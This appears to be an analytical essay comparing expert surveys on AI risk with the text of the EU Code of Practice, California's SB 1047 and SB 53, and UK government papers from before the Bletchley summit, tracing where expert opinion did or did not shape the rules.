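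Incident reporting gained the most detail. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first draft had also covered near misses, which several survey respondents specifically wanted companies to report, but in the final text companies report data on them only if it is part of a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

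In the third draft, the drafters also dropped their plan to attach key performance indicators to the Code, which would have shown how to measure compliance. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code had less detail on what companies should put in their risk frameworks and relied more on general principles.

### Why the texts match

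The Act itself is the simplest explanation for the match. Article 55 already required companies to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, and it was in force before Uuk and colleagues published their survey. The drafters would have had to cover both subjects even without any expert survey. Uuk and colleagues also took their four risks from the Act, so some resemblance between their survey and a code that implements the Act was inevitable.

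Outside testing was the only measure the drafters were really free to include or leave out, because the Act allowed it without requiring it. This makes it the best place to look for the survey's influence, but the drafters had other sources for the idea. The G7 code of conduct, which they name, already called for independent external testing. The timing also weakens the case for the survey's influence. The drafters started in October 2024, and the first draft and the survey both appeared in November. They could have seen the results early, but the published paper cannot have been the source of measures already in the first draft.

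Any effect the survey had should therefore be visible in what changed afterwards. The drafters made the rules more precise after November 2024, but they also added exemptions to outside testing, gave companies more time to report to the regulator and cut back the reporting of near misses. The last three changes move away from what respondents favoured. They look more like the result of comments from companies, though the drafters did not attribute individual changes to anyone in the drafts. The survey may still have helped supporters of outside testing prevent a larger retreat, but finding out would require access to the working groups' internal discussions.

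The risks do not line up very well either. The final Code requires every company to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Discrimination was one of the survey's four risks and was on the corresponding list in the first draft, but the final text mentions it only as an example of what companies should consider. Loss of control, one of the Code's main risks, was not in the survey, so drafters could not have drawn on the survey for ratings of whether audits reduce it.

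A survey and a code might also arrive at the same measures independently because the measures are broad. Breadth helped audits, assessments and incident reports in the survey. It also appeals to drafters who want rules to last through several generations of models, since none of the three commits anyone to a particular technical solution. Samwald and colleagues treat more specific safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, as examples that a company may choose from.

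EU rules also include something close to two practices that scored below average in the 2023 survey: notifying a government body before deployment and registering large training runs. Under Article 52 of the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. In the first draft of the Code of Practice, the drafters wanted companies to estimate the computing power before training began and notify the AI Office then. A regulator cannot supervise models it does not know about, which is reason enough to require notification, whatever its survey score. Any comparison of EU rules with the survey results should include these practices as well as the highest-rated ones.

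A law can match a survey's findings even when the survey is published later. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues reported that specialists were divided on the role of training compute thresholds. Under the final Code, published seven weeks earlier, companies are to define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and they may add other measures. The Code fits the survey's findings quite well, although its drafters could not have read the published paper.

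### People who worked on both

Rishi Bommasani is the most visible link, because he co-wrote the survey by Uuk and colleagues and became a vice-chair for the Code. According to a footnote in the survey, there is no connection between the two. This is believable because he was in Working Group 1, which dealt with transparency and copyright. The European Commission describes the Code's chapters as separately authored, and he did not co-write the safety and security chapter. He could have mentioned the survey's results to colleagues in other groups, but he was not responsible for writing the rules on audits, risk assessments and incidents.

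Markus Anderljung is a stronger link between the 2023 survey and the Code. He co-wrote the survey while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which dealt with governance. In the Code's first draft, that subject covers independent expert assessment, incident reporting and the responsibilities of company boards. He therefore helped to lead work on several practices that he had asked specialists about in the survey.

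The final text also contains a closer match than any of the three in the table. The Code includes the internal audit teams, chief risk officers and board risk committees that Schuett, Anderljung and their colleagues had found missing from the draft AI Act. Samwald and colleagues presume that a company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk properly if, among other things, it has:

- given oversight to a board committee, such as a risk committee or audit committee
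- made a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, with no responsibility for the business activities that create the risk
- assigned assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent in support

Anderljung and a specific set of recommendations both connect the survey to this part of the Code. Together they are better evidence than either alone, but I would not call them proof that the survey changed the text. Banks and insurers have organised risk management this way for decades, so anyone familiar with corporate governance might have proposed it. Anderljung was one of nine authors, and the Code does not record who suggested what. He may also have favoured these arrangements before the survey.

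After the Code was finished, some of its drafters worked openly with people who had worked on the surveys. Marta Ziosi, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, according to the AI Standards Hub. In April 2026 she published a memo with sixteen co-authors, including Risto Uuk, who led the 2024 survey, and Robert Trager, who had worked on the survey about thresholds. The memo is about a phrase in the Code that could make expert agreement matter in law.

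### "State of the art" as a legal standard

The Code often requires companies to use methods that are at least "state of the art", so the drafters did not have to list methods that would soon be out of date. Samwald and colleagues distinguish this from "best practice", which they define as what model providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Companies must meet this standard when they test models, work out how harm might occur, and estimate its probability and severity. If the AI Office asks, they must also be able to justify their methods.

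METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reads the Code's first commitment as requiring companies to meet and exceed best practice. But the Code gives no procedure for deciding what counts as the forefront. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. Companies would then largely set their own standard, and a practice that none of them liked might never be included.

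In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo co-written with Ziosi and Uuk, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue against letting providers decide what counts as the state of the art. They reason that best practice depends on what providers accept, so if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, it must rest on something else. They propose scientific discourse among scholars, civil society and independent experts. A summary of the same title by The Future Society (2026), a think tank involved in the memo, gives three examples of how to validate a claim: peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation.

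Expert elicitation means asking experts for their judgement in a structured way, and a specialist survey is one form of it. Suppose a company uses written questions to test whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and the AI Office asks why it chose this method. Suppose also that a survey of people who design such tests has found that nearly all of them consider written questions inadequate and prefer to have the model attempt realistic attacks in a simulated network. Under the approach in the memo, the AI Office could use the survey as evidence that the company's method is no longer state of the art, and the company would have to defend its method or change it.

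The memo proposes three criteria for such decisions, and the existing surveys meet them only in part.

- Availability means that companies can technically adopt the measure. Uuk and colleagues let respondents mark a measure as not feasible, so their survey has some evidence on this.
- Proportionality weighs effectiveness against burden. The same survey asked about effectiveness but not about cost.
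- Verifiability means that outsiders can check the claim, through documented methods and, for tests, reproducible results. A survey can document its questions and its sample, but repeating it shows only whether experts still hold the same opinion.

The surveys are also too general for this purpose. Knowing that 98% of respondents support testing for dangerous capabilities does not help the AI Office choose between two tests. Widespread agreement may also be a poor guide to the forefront of a field, because new methods usually have few supporters at first. A survey would be more useful for showing that experts have abandoned an old method than for identifying the best new one.

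Experts may also not agree enough for such surveys to find a consensus. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), another paper from the Oxford initiative, identifies the areas where the field must make progress before it can reach a robust and meaningful consensus. Its acknowledgements include Alexander Zacherl, who was a vice-chair for the Code. The legal standard is largely about methods, and experts may disagree about most of these even if they agree that companies should manage risk.

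The memo's proposals would give experts a regular way to advise the regulator. The Future Society recommends that the AI Office collect structured insights from leading researchers, government AI safety institutes and professional evaluators, keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, and ask its Scientific Panel of independent experts for opinions on disputed claims. These recommendations come from outside the Commission, which is free to ignore them. If it did adopt them, the choice of experts would have legal consequences, and companies would have good reason to challenge it.

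Under the Code, companies may draw on expert interviews and panels when they gather background information about a risk, and may take surveys into account when they estimate how soon their models will reach the next risk tier. In both cases, the company decides whom to ask and how to interpret the answers.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It is unclear whether it has used expert agreement as evidence in the two months since. Companies give the AI Office justifications for their methods on request and under confidentiality rules, so the public may not hear of the first dispute over a survey.

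## US state bills on frontier AI

In California, survey figures appeared in the publicity for SB 1047 but not in two long analyses of the bill by committee staff. Staff relied on open letters, company promises and technical documents instead. For its first ten weeks, the bill contained a clause that would have given legal force to agreement among experts, and a survey of specialists could have served as evidence of that agreement.

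### The 70% and 73% figures

When Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in February 2024, it described the safety commitments that AI companies had already made, then cited the two figures to support the claim that "experts remain concerned" about future models. After the veto almost eight months later, the office repeated both figures in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. It credited them to "a recent survey", which it again did not name.

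The source is almost certainly the survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published in January 2024, a month before the announcement. Both percentages match, and so do the words "substantial" and "extreme", which were answer options in the survey. The office was right to call the respondents AI researchers. Their answers are weaker support for a sentence about "experts" if that means people who study the dangers of AI, since few of the respondents did.

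The office also reworded both questions. For the 70% figure, AI Impacts had asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The office wrote that safety "should be prioritized in AI research more than it is today". Someone can want more money for safety research without wanting every AI project to put safety first or wanting a new law. The result best supports CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 1047, which was meant partly for research on safe deployment. This part of the bill caused little controversy, and even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, commended it.

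The 73% figure comes from respondents' ratings of how much concern each of several scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In this scenario, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The office shortened this to a concern that AI "would fall into the hands of dangerous groups", which sounds more like the theft of a model. The original wording would have supported the bill better, because the bill's list of hazardous capabilities began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

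The ratings measure how much concern respondents thought a scenario deserved, not how likely they thought it was. A respondent could think an engineered plague very improbable and still choose "extreme". Even more respondents (86%) thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, which SB 1047 did not address.

Neither question mentioned anything the bill would have required of companies. The 2023 specialist survey by Schuett and colleagues did, and Wiener's office could have used it to argue that duties such as testing models before release were uncontroversial among specialists. The office never explained its choice. One possible reason is that "AI researchers" sounds like a whole profession, whereas the specialist survey covered a small, hand-picked group.

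The AI Impacts survey figures served to justify the bill but are very unlikely to have prompted it. Wiener had published an outline of the legislation, numbered SB 294, in September 2023, before AI Impacts collected its survey responses.

### What committee staff cited

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is a 38-page analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. Neither contains a survey of specialists or researchers, or a public poll. Both reprint a statement by Wiener that shares whole sentences with his press release but omits the 70% and 73% figures.

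A legislator who read either document in full would not have come across a survey, but someone may have used survey figures elsewhere in the process. Other committees also considered the bill, witnesses spoke at hearings, and staff printed only extracts from the letters they received.

To show that experts were worried, staff quoted the following.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Who organised it | Organiser's position on SB 1047 |
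|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 principles with named endorsers | Future of Life Institute | Wrote in support before the April hearing |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Open letter | Future of Life Institute | Wrote in support before the April hearing |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Open letter of one sentence | Center for AI Safety | Its Action Fund co-sponsored the bill |
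| *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, March 2024 | Think-tank report | Center for a New American Security | None listed |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 (Assembly analysis only) | Open letter | Current and former staff of AI companies | None listed |

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps to write it. Two organisations that wanted SB 1047 to pass had therefore organised three of the five items, including both letters that the Senate staff quoted. The staff named both groups as supporters but did not point out their connection to the documents, so a legislator could easily have mistaken these for independent signs of agreement.

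The letters were more useful than a survey for this purpose because staff could list the signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and citing a chief executive's signature can embarrass a company that later opposes a bill in a way that citing 98% of anonymous respondents cannot.

The Asilomar principles put similar pressure on legislators who thought the bill was based on science fiction, because the Legislature had formally endorsed the principles in 2018 as guiding values for AI policy. Senate staff summarised them and put in bold the point that the risks of AI are "potentially catastrophic or existential".

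Staff also cited company promises to argue that the bill's requirements were reasonable. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described such testing in written testimony to the US Senate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill would require similar safeguards from the same companies. A survey of specialists could have supported this point only indirectly, through anonymous answers from some of the companies' employees.

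The Assembly staff copied most of the material on expert concern from the Senate analysis, with credit, and put the new "Right to Warn" letter at the top. The letter warned of risks as severe as human extinction, and staff quoted that phrase again in their summary of the amended bill. The Assembly analysis therefore adds little independent research on what experts think. If the Senate staff had included the misworded survey figures, the Assembly staff would probably have copied them too.

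### Evidence that changed the text

For some amendments, the documents show where the change came from, which helps to show what influence from a survey would have looked like.

The definition of AI is the clearest case, because its wording can be traced from the source documents through the Senate staff's analysis to the bill. The staff compared definitions from the OECD, the EU AI Act and NIST, the US standards agency, and then proposed their own. They took most of the wording from the OECD and the EU AI Act, and the word "engineered" from NIST. By 16 April the bill defined an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", followed by the rest of the committee's proposed definition.

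The Assembly staff also doubted that the bill set the right threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least a set amount of computing power became responsible for the result, and below that threshold the original developer remained responsible. Staff cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A user could apparently change a model's behaviour while staying far below the threshold. The committee proposed letting a new state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

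The leaked figures came from a Twitter post, and the staff warned that they might not be entirely reliable. They were much less respectable evidence than a published survey, but they were relevant to the committee's decision.

Specialists had supported third-party audits almost unanimously. The bill originally told developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". Before the April hearing, the Future of Life Institute wrote to the committee that companies should not assess themselves, and asked it either to let the state audit developers or to require independent audits. Senate staff quoted the letter and agreed that independent audits might be critical. In June, the Assembly committee proposed making them compulsory from 2028. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required them annually starting in January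 2026.

The lobbying letter could plausibly have led to the audit requirement without any survey playing a part. The letter may not have been decisive, since other people also wanted audits. The final requirement, a yearly audit of the developer's compliance with the law, also differed from the pre-release model audits that survey respondents had endorsed.

According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the most significant amendment to the bill prevented the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices until critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic, an AI company, had asked for this change.

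Company practices easily explain the rest of the bill's resemblance to specialist opinion. Wiener told the Senate committee that he had modelled the duties on practices that leading developers had pioneered, and Schuett and colleagues had also drawn on company practices when they wrote their questionnaire.

### A clause that gave expert agreement legal force

The first version of the California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "covered guidance" and required developers to use it. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, incorporating all covered guidance into that determination. If it could not rule them out, it had to implement all covered guidance before training.

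Covered guidance included official guidance, standards from standard-setting organisations, and the safety practices of comparable developers. It also included practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". The March text that the Senate committee examined still contained this clause.

The bill did not specify how to establish what experts recognised, and no published document suggests that its drafters had surveys in mind. But a survey would have been obvious evidence to bring to court. Suppose a developer had released a model without an outside audit, the model had helped someone attack a power grid, and the attorney general had sued. To show that the developer had ignored covered guidance, the attorney general might have pointed to the 98% who agreed in the 2023 survey that labs should commission third-party audits before deployment.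 Under the March text, a first violation could have cost the developer up to 10% of what it had spent developing the model, excluding labour.

The developer's lawyers would have had several good replies:

- Almost half of the respondents worked for AI companies, and the clause counted only experts in academia and the nonprofit sector. At most 26 of the 51 respondents would have qualified.
- The organisers had chosen whom to invite, and partly from people they knew. The lawyers could have named other relevant experts who never received the questionnaire.
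- Respondents said what labs should do. That may not show that they recognised an existing standard.
- The statement about audits was one sentence long. It did not specify what an auditor should examine, so a company could not have known what would satisfy it.

The attorney general might still have won on audits, where respondents overwhelmingly agreed. The harder problem was that the clause set no threshold for "generally recognized." A majority of respondents had agreed with 49 of the 50 statements in the survey, including that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one. If a court had accepted the survey and taken "generally recognized" to mean recognized by more than half, this statement could have become a legal limit on AI progress in California, even though it had one of the lowest average scores in the survey and no legislator would have voted on it.

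Before the April hearing, a coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it was unclear what would count under the definition as "industry best practices" or as a standard-setting organisation. In the passage that committee staff quoted, the coalition did not single out the words about experts. It wanted the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Wiener replied that the definition was open-ended on purpose, because nobody could yet list all the right guidelines or the bodies that would write them. The committee's staff called the language "arguably overly vague" and thought it might need to be clearer.

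The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, two weeks after the hearing, no longer included the words about experts. Later amendments weakened the rest of the definition and then removed it.

| Version | Whose guidance or practice counted | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February 2024 | State and federal bodies, standard-setting organisations, comparable developers, and experts in academia or nonprofits | Implement all of it |
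| Amended, 16 April 2024 | State and federal bodies, and comparable developers | Implement all of it |
| Assembly committee's proposal, 18 June 2024 | State and federal bodies, and "reputable standard-setting organizations" | Consider it |
| Passed, August 2024 | No definition of covered guidance | Take account of industry best practices in a yearly review of its safety protocol |

The April amendment solved part of the vagueness problem but gave AI companies more influence over the standard. Developers still had to follow what comparable companies did, but a practice that outside experts favoured no longer counted if all companies disliked it. Critics of the EU's Code of Practice later raised the same worry about letting AI companies decide what is state of the art.

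The final bill still gave experts a role, as members of a state board. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, made up of AI and safety experts, which would have approved the state's guidance and regulations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would not have been obliged to follow the guidance. Courts and companies can deal with a board more easily than with the general opinion of a field, because a board can publish dated decisions. Having a board also greatly reduces the need for surveys to establish what experts think.

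### How opponents and the governor responded

The Chamber of Progress attacked the expert warnings, telling the Senate committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". Staff answered that this contrasted directly with public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. They again quoted the extinction statement, along with endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

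Citing famous names was a fair reply to the suggestion that nobody serious believed in the threats. But it did not show how common the belief was, and even a unanimous field could be wrong about technology that does not exist yet. A survey of researchers would have partly addressed the first weakness. The staff could have reported how many respondents saw a serious chance of extremely bad outcomes, though they would also have had to mention that most were optimistic overall.

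The Chamber of Commerce coalition, by contrast, barely disputed expert opinion. It acknowledged "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models" and argued that the bill targeted the wrong models. Its main complaints were about feasibility, cost, conflict with federal policy, and the use of computing power to decide which models the bill covered. Evidence of experts' fears would not resolve these complaints. A specialist survey might even have helped the opponents on the last one, since Schuett and colleagues reported in 2025 that specialists were divided over using training compute to gauge risk.

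In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, though he did not deny the danger. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. In a release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that "leading AI minds" had crafted the bill and called any implication that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

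Newsom was asking for evidence about models, but Wiener pointed to the standing of the people who had helped with the bill. The survey figures in the same release have a similar weakness, because they show that many researchers were worried in 2023, but not whether a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold, could help someone build a weapon.

The office also wrote that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill and that support was even stronger among tech workers. It gave no percentages and named no pollster, so these claims are harder to check than the 70% and 73% figures. They do address a different objection, that the bill lacked popular backing. After a veto, public support may have mattered more to a politician than the views of people who publish at AI conferences.

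### The working group and SB 53

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models the same month as the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked the group for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. It published its final report on 17 June 2025.

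Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew heavily on this report. After the Legislature passed the bill in September 2025, his office issued *What They Are Saying*, a release meant to persuade Newsom to sign. The release dropped the 70% and 73% figures and cited no other survey or poll. Instead, it quoted the working group's finding that evidence had grown since its March 2025 draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of models. The group had also pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own reports about their models.

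This was the evidence about models that Newsom had asked for, and it came from a panel he had appointed. Citing it made political sense because he could hardly dismiss his own experts. It is also better evidence for a safety law than the survey figures were. A company's report that its model has become more useful to someone building a weapon is more direct evidence of the danger than a general expression of concern, although companies decide what to test and publish.

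The office stretched the report somewhat. It wrote near the top that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the working group, and further down that the report "does not endorse specific legislation". Both statements can be true, but a busy reader might take the first to mean the experts had approved the bill.

The 2024 specialist survey may have reached SB 53 through Rishi Bommasani, who co-authored the survey and helped write the working group's report. He is a possible channel in Brussels too, but probably a more important one in California, where the report covered the whole subject. However, he was one of many contributors and had published widely on AI policy before either project, so his part in both does not show that the survey results affected the report.

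The content of SB 53 is little evidence that the survey guided it. According to the release, large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. Incident reporting and third-party audits both ranked near the top of the 2024 survey, but the release lists no requirement to commission audits. SB 1047 had included that requirement before Uuk and colleagues published their results, so Wiener's second bill moved away from one of the survey's strongest findings after it was published. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a more likely reason for the change than expert opinion.

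Officials and researchers continued to appeal to expert agreement without citing figures. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 for a September 2025 hearing, begins with the catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of" and the working group that followed the veto. In Wiener's release, Stuart Russell said AI researchers and the heads of big AI companies agreed that the technology "could potentially cause catastrophes" soon.

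Russell had already signed the pause letter and answered the 2023 survey. His claim is modest if read literally, because "could potentially" is compatible with a very small chance. The AI Impacts survey only partly supports it. Many respondents saw some chance of extremely bad outcomes, but the question was about the long run, not the near future. The MIT panel's estimates for 2030 would have been more relevant to his claim, but MIT published them nine months after the release.

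### New York and Illinois

The California findings do not show whether supporters of New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 relied on specialist surveys, researcher surveys, polls or documented incidents, and that question remains open. New York legislators publish a sponsor's memorandum justifying each bill, and both states publish transcripts of floor debates. These are the first places to look for citations, whether or not they name the source.

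When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, its members could have cited both the 2023 and the 2024 specialist surveys, whereas only the first was available throughout California's debate on SB 1047. But California's working group did not publish its final report until that month, so the drafters of the RAISE Act had at most the March draft. Illinois legislators considering SB 315 in 2026 also had the survey on thresholds and an enacted California law, SB 53, that they could copy. If the Illinois bill resembles specialist opinion, researchers should therefore compare its text with that of SB 53 before claiming that a survey influenced it.

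## UK policy papers

Two of the three papers the UK government published before the Bletchley Park summit cite surveys of AI researchers by name and warn readers about the surveys' weaknesses. The EU texts and Senator Wiener's press releases do neither. None of the three UK papers names the 2023 specialist survey in its text or notes, although the results had been public for five months and Schuett and colleagues had suggested that the UK government use them.

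The government needed a striking number less than Wiener did. He was asking a legislature to pass a bill, while the government was preparing a discussion between countries and companies. Each paper also carries a notice that it is not government policy. Officials could therefore leave disagreements among experts unresolved.

### When human-level AI might arrive

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023.

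GO-Science notes that people have surveyed AI experts since the early 1970s, and it cites six publications, from a 1973 article in *Nature* to the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2022. It warns that the surveys are hard to compare because they used different questions and definitions, and that they can have small samples, poor design and selection bias. Its source for this warning is an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about the popular claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. GO-Science cited this critique of survey headlines about four months before Wiener's office put two such headlines in a press release.

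GO-Science reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The experts it consulted gave answers ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not think it was possible at all. GO-Science says in a note that these answers do not come from a large survey and that it makes "no claim of a statistically representative sample".

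The second range is wider partly because it comes from the individual opinions of the consulted experts. The dates from 2040 to 2068 appear to be overall results, one per survey, which don't show the most extreme answers. Someone who saw only the survey range could easily conclude that researchers disagree by about three decades, when some of them disagree about whether it will happen at all.

GO-Science also points out that many of those who predict AGI in the near future have a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally cannot see inside the models. Some of its own sources have a commercial interest too, since seven of the 50 people it thanks by name worked at Google DeepMind, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

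Annex A gives estimates that lie decades apart, names the surveys they come from and explains why they may be wrong. The SB 1047 release quoted a single figure, that 73% of researchers were worried, and gave readers no way to check it. But Annex A's approach makes the evidence almost useless for advocacy, since "between 2025 and never" supports neither hurrying nor waiting.

The dates also have limited bearing on the conclusions. GO-Science argues that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. It wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead of picking a forecast. In one, a company launches a system that seems to qualify as AGI. In another, investors disappointed by AI's progress move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. Policymakers can test a proposal against all five scenarios, and one that works in each does not depend on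 a majority of experts being right.

However, one majority view did shape the scenarios. GO-Science says it left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts it spoke to agreed that risks could not be fully dealt with unless governments intervened. This is clearer evidence of expert opinion changing an official text than any linking a survey to the EU Code or SB 1047. GO-Science does not report how many experts agreed or how it chose the people it asked.

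### What "many experts" means

GO-Science is much less careful with its evidence on the chance that AI could cause human extinction or the collapse of society. It writes that nobody can rule the threat out, but that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". It gives no number or reference for this sentence, so "many" could mean 15 of the 50 or 45 of them. The note about unrepresentative samples covers only the dates.

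"Highly unlikely" is also ambiguous. Annex A includes the scale that UK intelligence analysts use to turn words into probabilities, and on that scale "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%. A chance of 5% or less is a "remote chance". If GO-Science was following the scale, many experts believed that AI had at least a one in ten chance of ending or wrecking civilisation, which is far more alarming than the sentence sounds. GO-Science may well have meant the words in their everyday sense, because it later describes the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not on the scale.

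In the survey AI Impacts ran that October, the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. The words used to describe that figure matter a great deal. A campaigner can present it as evidence that researchers fear their own work, while on the government's scale it would count as a "remote chance", which is lower than "highly unlikely". A percentage has its own faults, but it would have avoided this confusion.

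GO-Science was right to be wary of surveys, but it was less wary of its own conversations. Conversations help officials find arguments and risks they have missed, but they are a poor way to find out how many experts hold an opinion. Even a flawed survey is usually better for that, provided that the reader can see the flaws. A sentence about what "many experts" think would have been stronger if it had included a survey result and its response rate.

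### A careful citation, and a less careful reply

*Frontier AI*, the UK government discussion paper on capabilities and risks to which Annex A is attached, has the most complete survey citation of any official text discussed so far. In its main text, *Frontier AI* reports that the median respondent in some surveys of machine learning researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10%, and adds that critics have faulted these surveys.

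A note then identifies three surveys, which had 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 20%, 20% and 17%. It adds that the organisers of the two older surveys checked whether the people who answered differed from those who did not. They found no significant bias, but could have missed differences they had not measured. The SB 1047 release gives none of this information. It also omits the question wording, as does the note, but a reader can look that up.

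The two UK papers rely on some of the same surveys but convey very different levels of urgency. *Frontier AI* gives 2035 as the year when the chance passes 10%, while Annex A gives a range of 2040 to 2068 for when it reaches 50%. Both are legitimate, but the 10% date is more useful for deciding when to start preparing, since governments prepare for floods and pandemics that they do not expect in any given year.

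After citing the survey result, *Frontier AI* states that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI that generally matches human performance within twenty years and do not agree that it is a concern. The part about dates does not contradict the surveys. A person who gives human-level AI a 15% chance by 2035 does not expect it by 2035, and may not expect it by 2043 either. The statement about "other researchers" could therefore describe many of the survey respondents.

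Officials examined three surveys closely but seem to have accepted the opposing evidence more or less on trust. That evidence consists of a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and an opinion article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claim that AGI is near. The note gives no response rate, number of respondents or results for the survey. The note's phrase "if not most" is a claim about proportions, which an article by one critic cannot support.

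The government also used researcher surveys to assess how well experts predict AI progress. It reports that progress had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains and fallen short of them in others, citing a scoring of the forecasts AI Impacts collected in 2016 and an essay on how language models had surprised forecasters. This record is relevant to any law based on expert forecasts, but neither of the California committee analyses of SB 1047 considered it.

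### Disagreement about loss of control

Eight people reviewed *Frontier AI* before publication. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk; Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The others were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. The UK government states that the reviewers only provided comments and that the paper does not represent their views, so their participation is not evidence that they endorsed it.

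A panel like this may help explain why the government so often repeats that experts disagree about loss of control. The discussion opens with the concern of "some experts" that advanced AI systems will seek influence at people's expense, and immediately adds that "this is contested". It reports that experts "significantly disagree on how likely it is" that an AI system would actively work to reduce human control, and that those who think it likely disagree about when it would happen. It ends by calling loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

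According to the central passage, many experts think people are very unlikely to lose control of advanced AI, and some of them argue that the subject distracts from present harms. Many others are concerned that this could happen, permanently and with catastrophic results. The passage shows that both camps exist and include serious people, which is more than Wiener's releases conveyed. But it doesn't give their relative sizes, so the wording would be equally accurate if the field were evenly split or if one camp were nine times the size of the other.

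The notes do not show what share of experts holds each view. The government cites one opinion article for the doubters, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and for the worried it cites Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement, which more than 100 AI professors had signed. California Senate staff used the same statement and the same two names the following spring. The statement is also weak evidence about loss of control, because its one sentence does not mention it and a professor who signed could have been thinking of engineered viruses.

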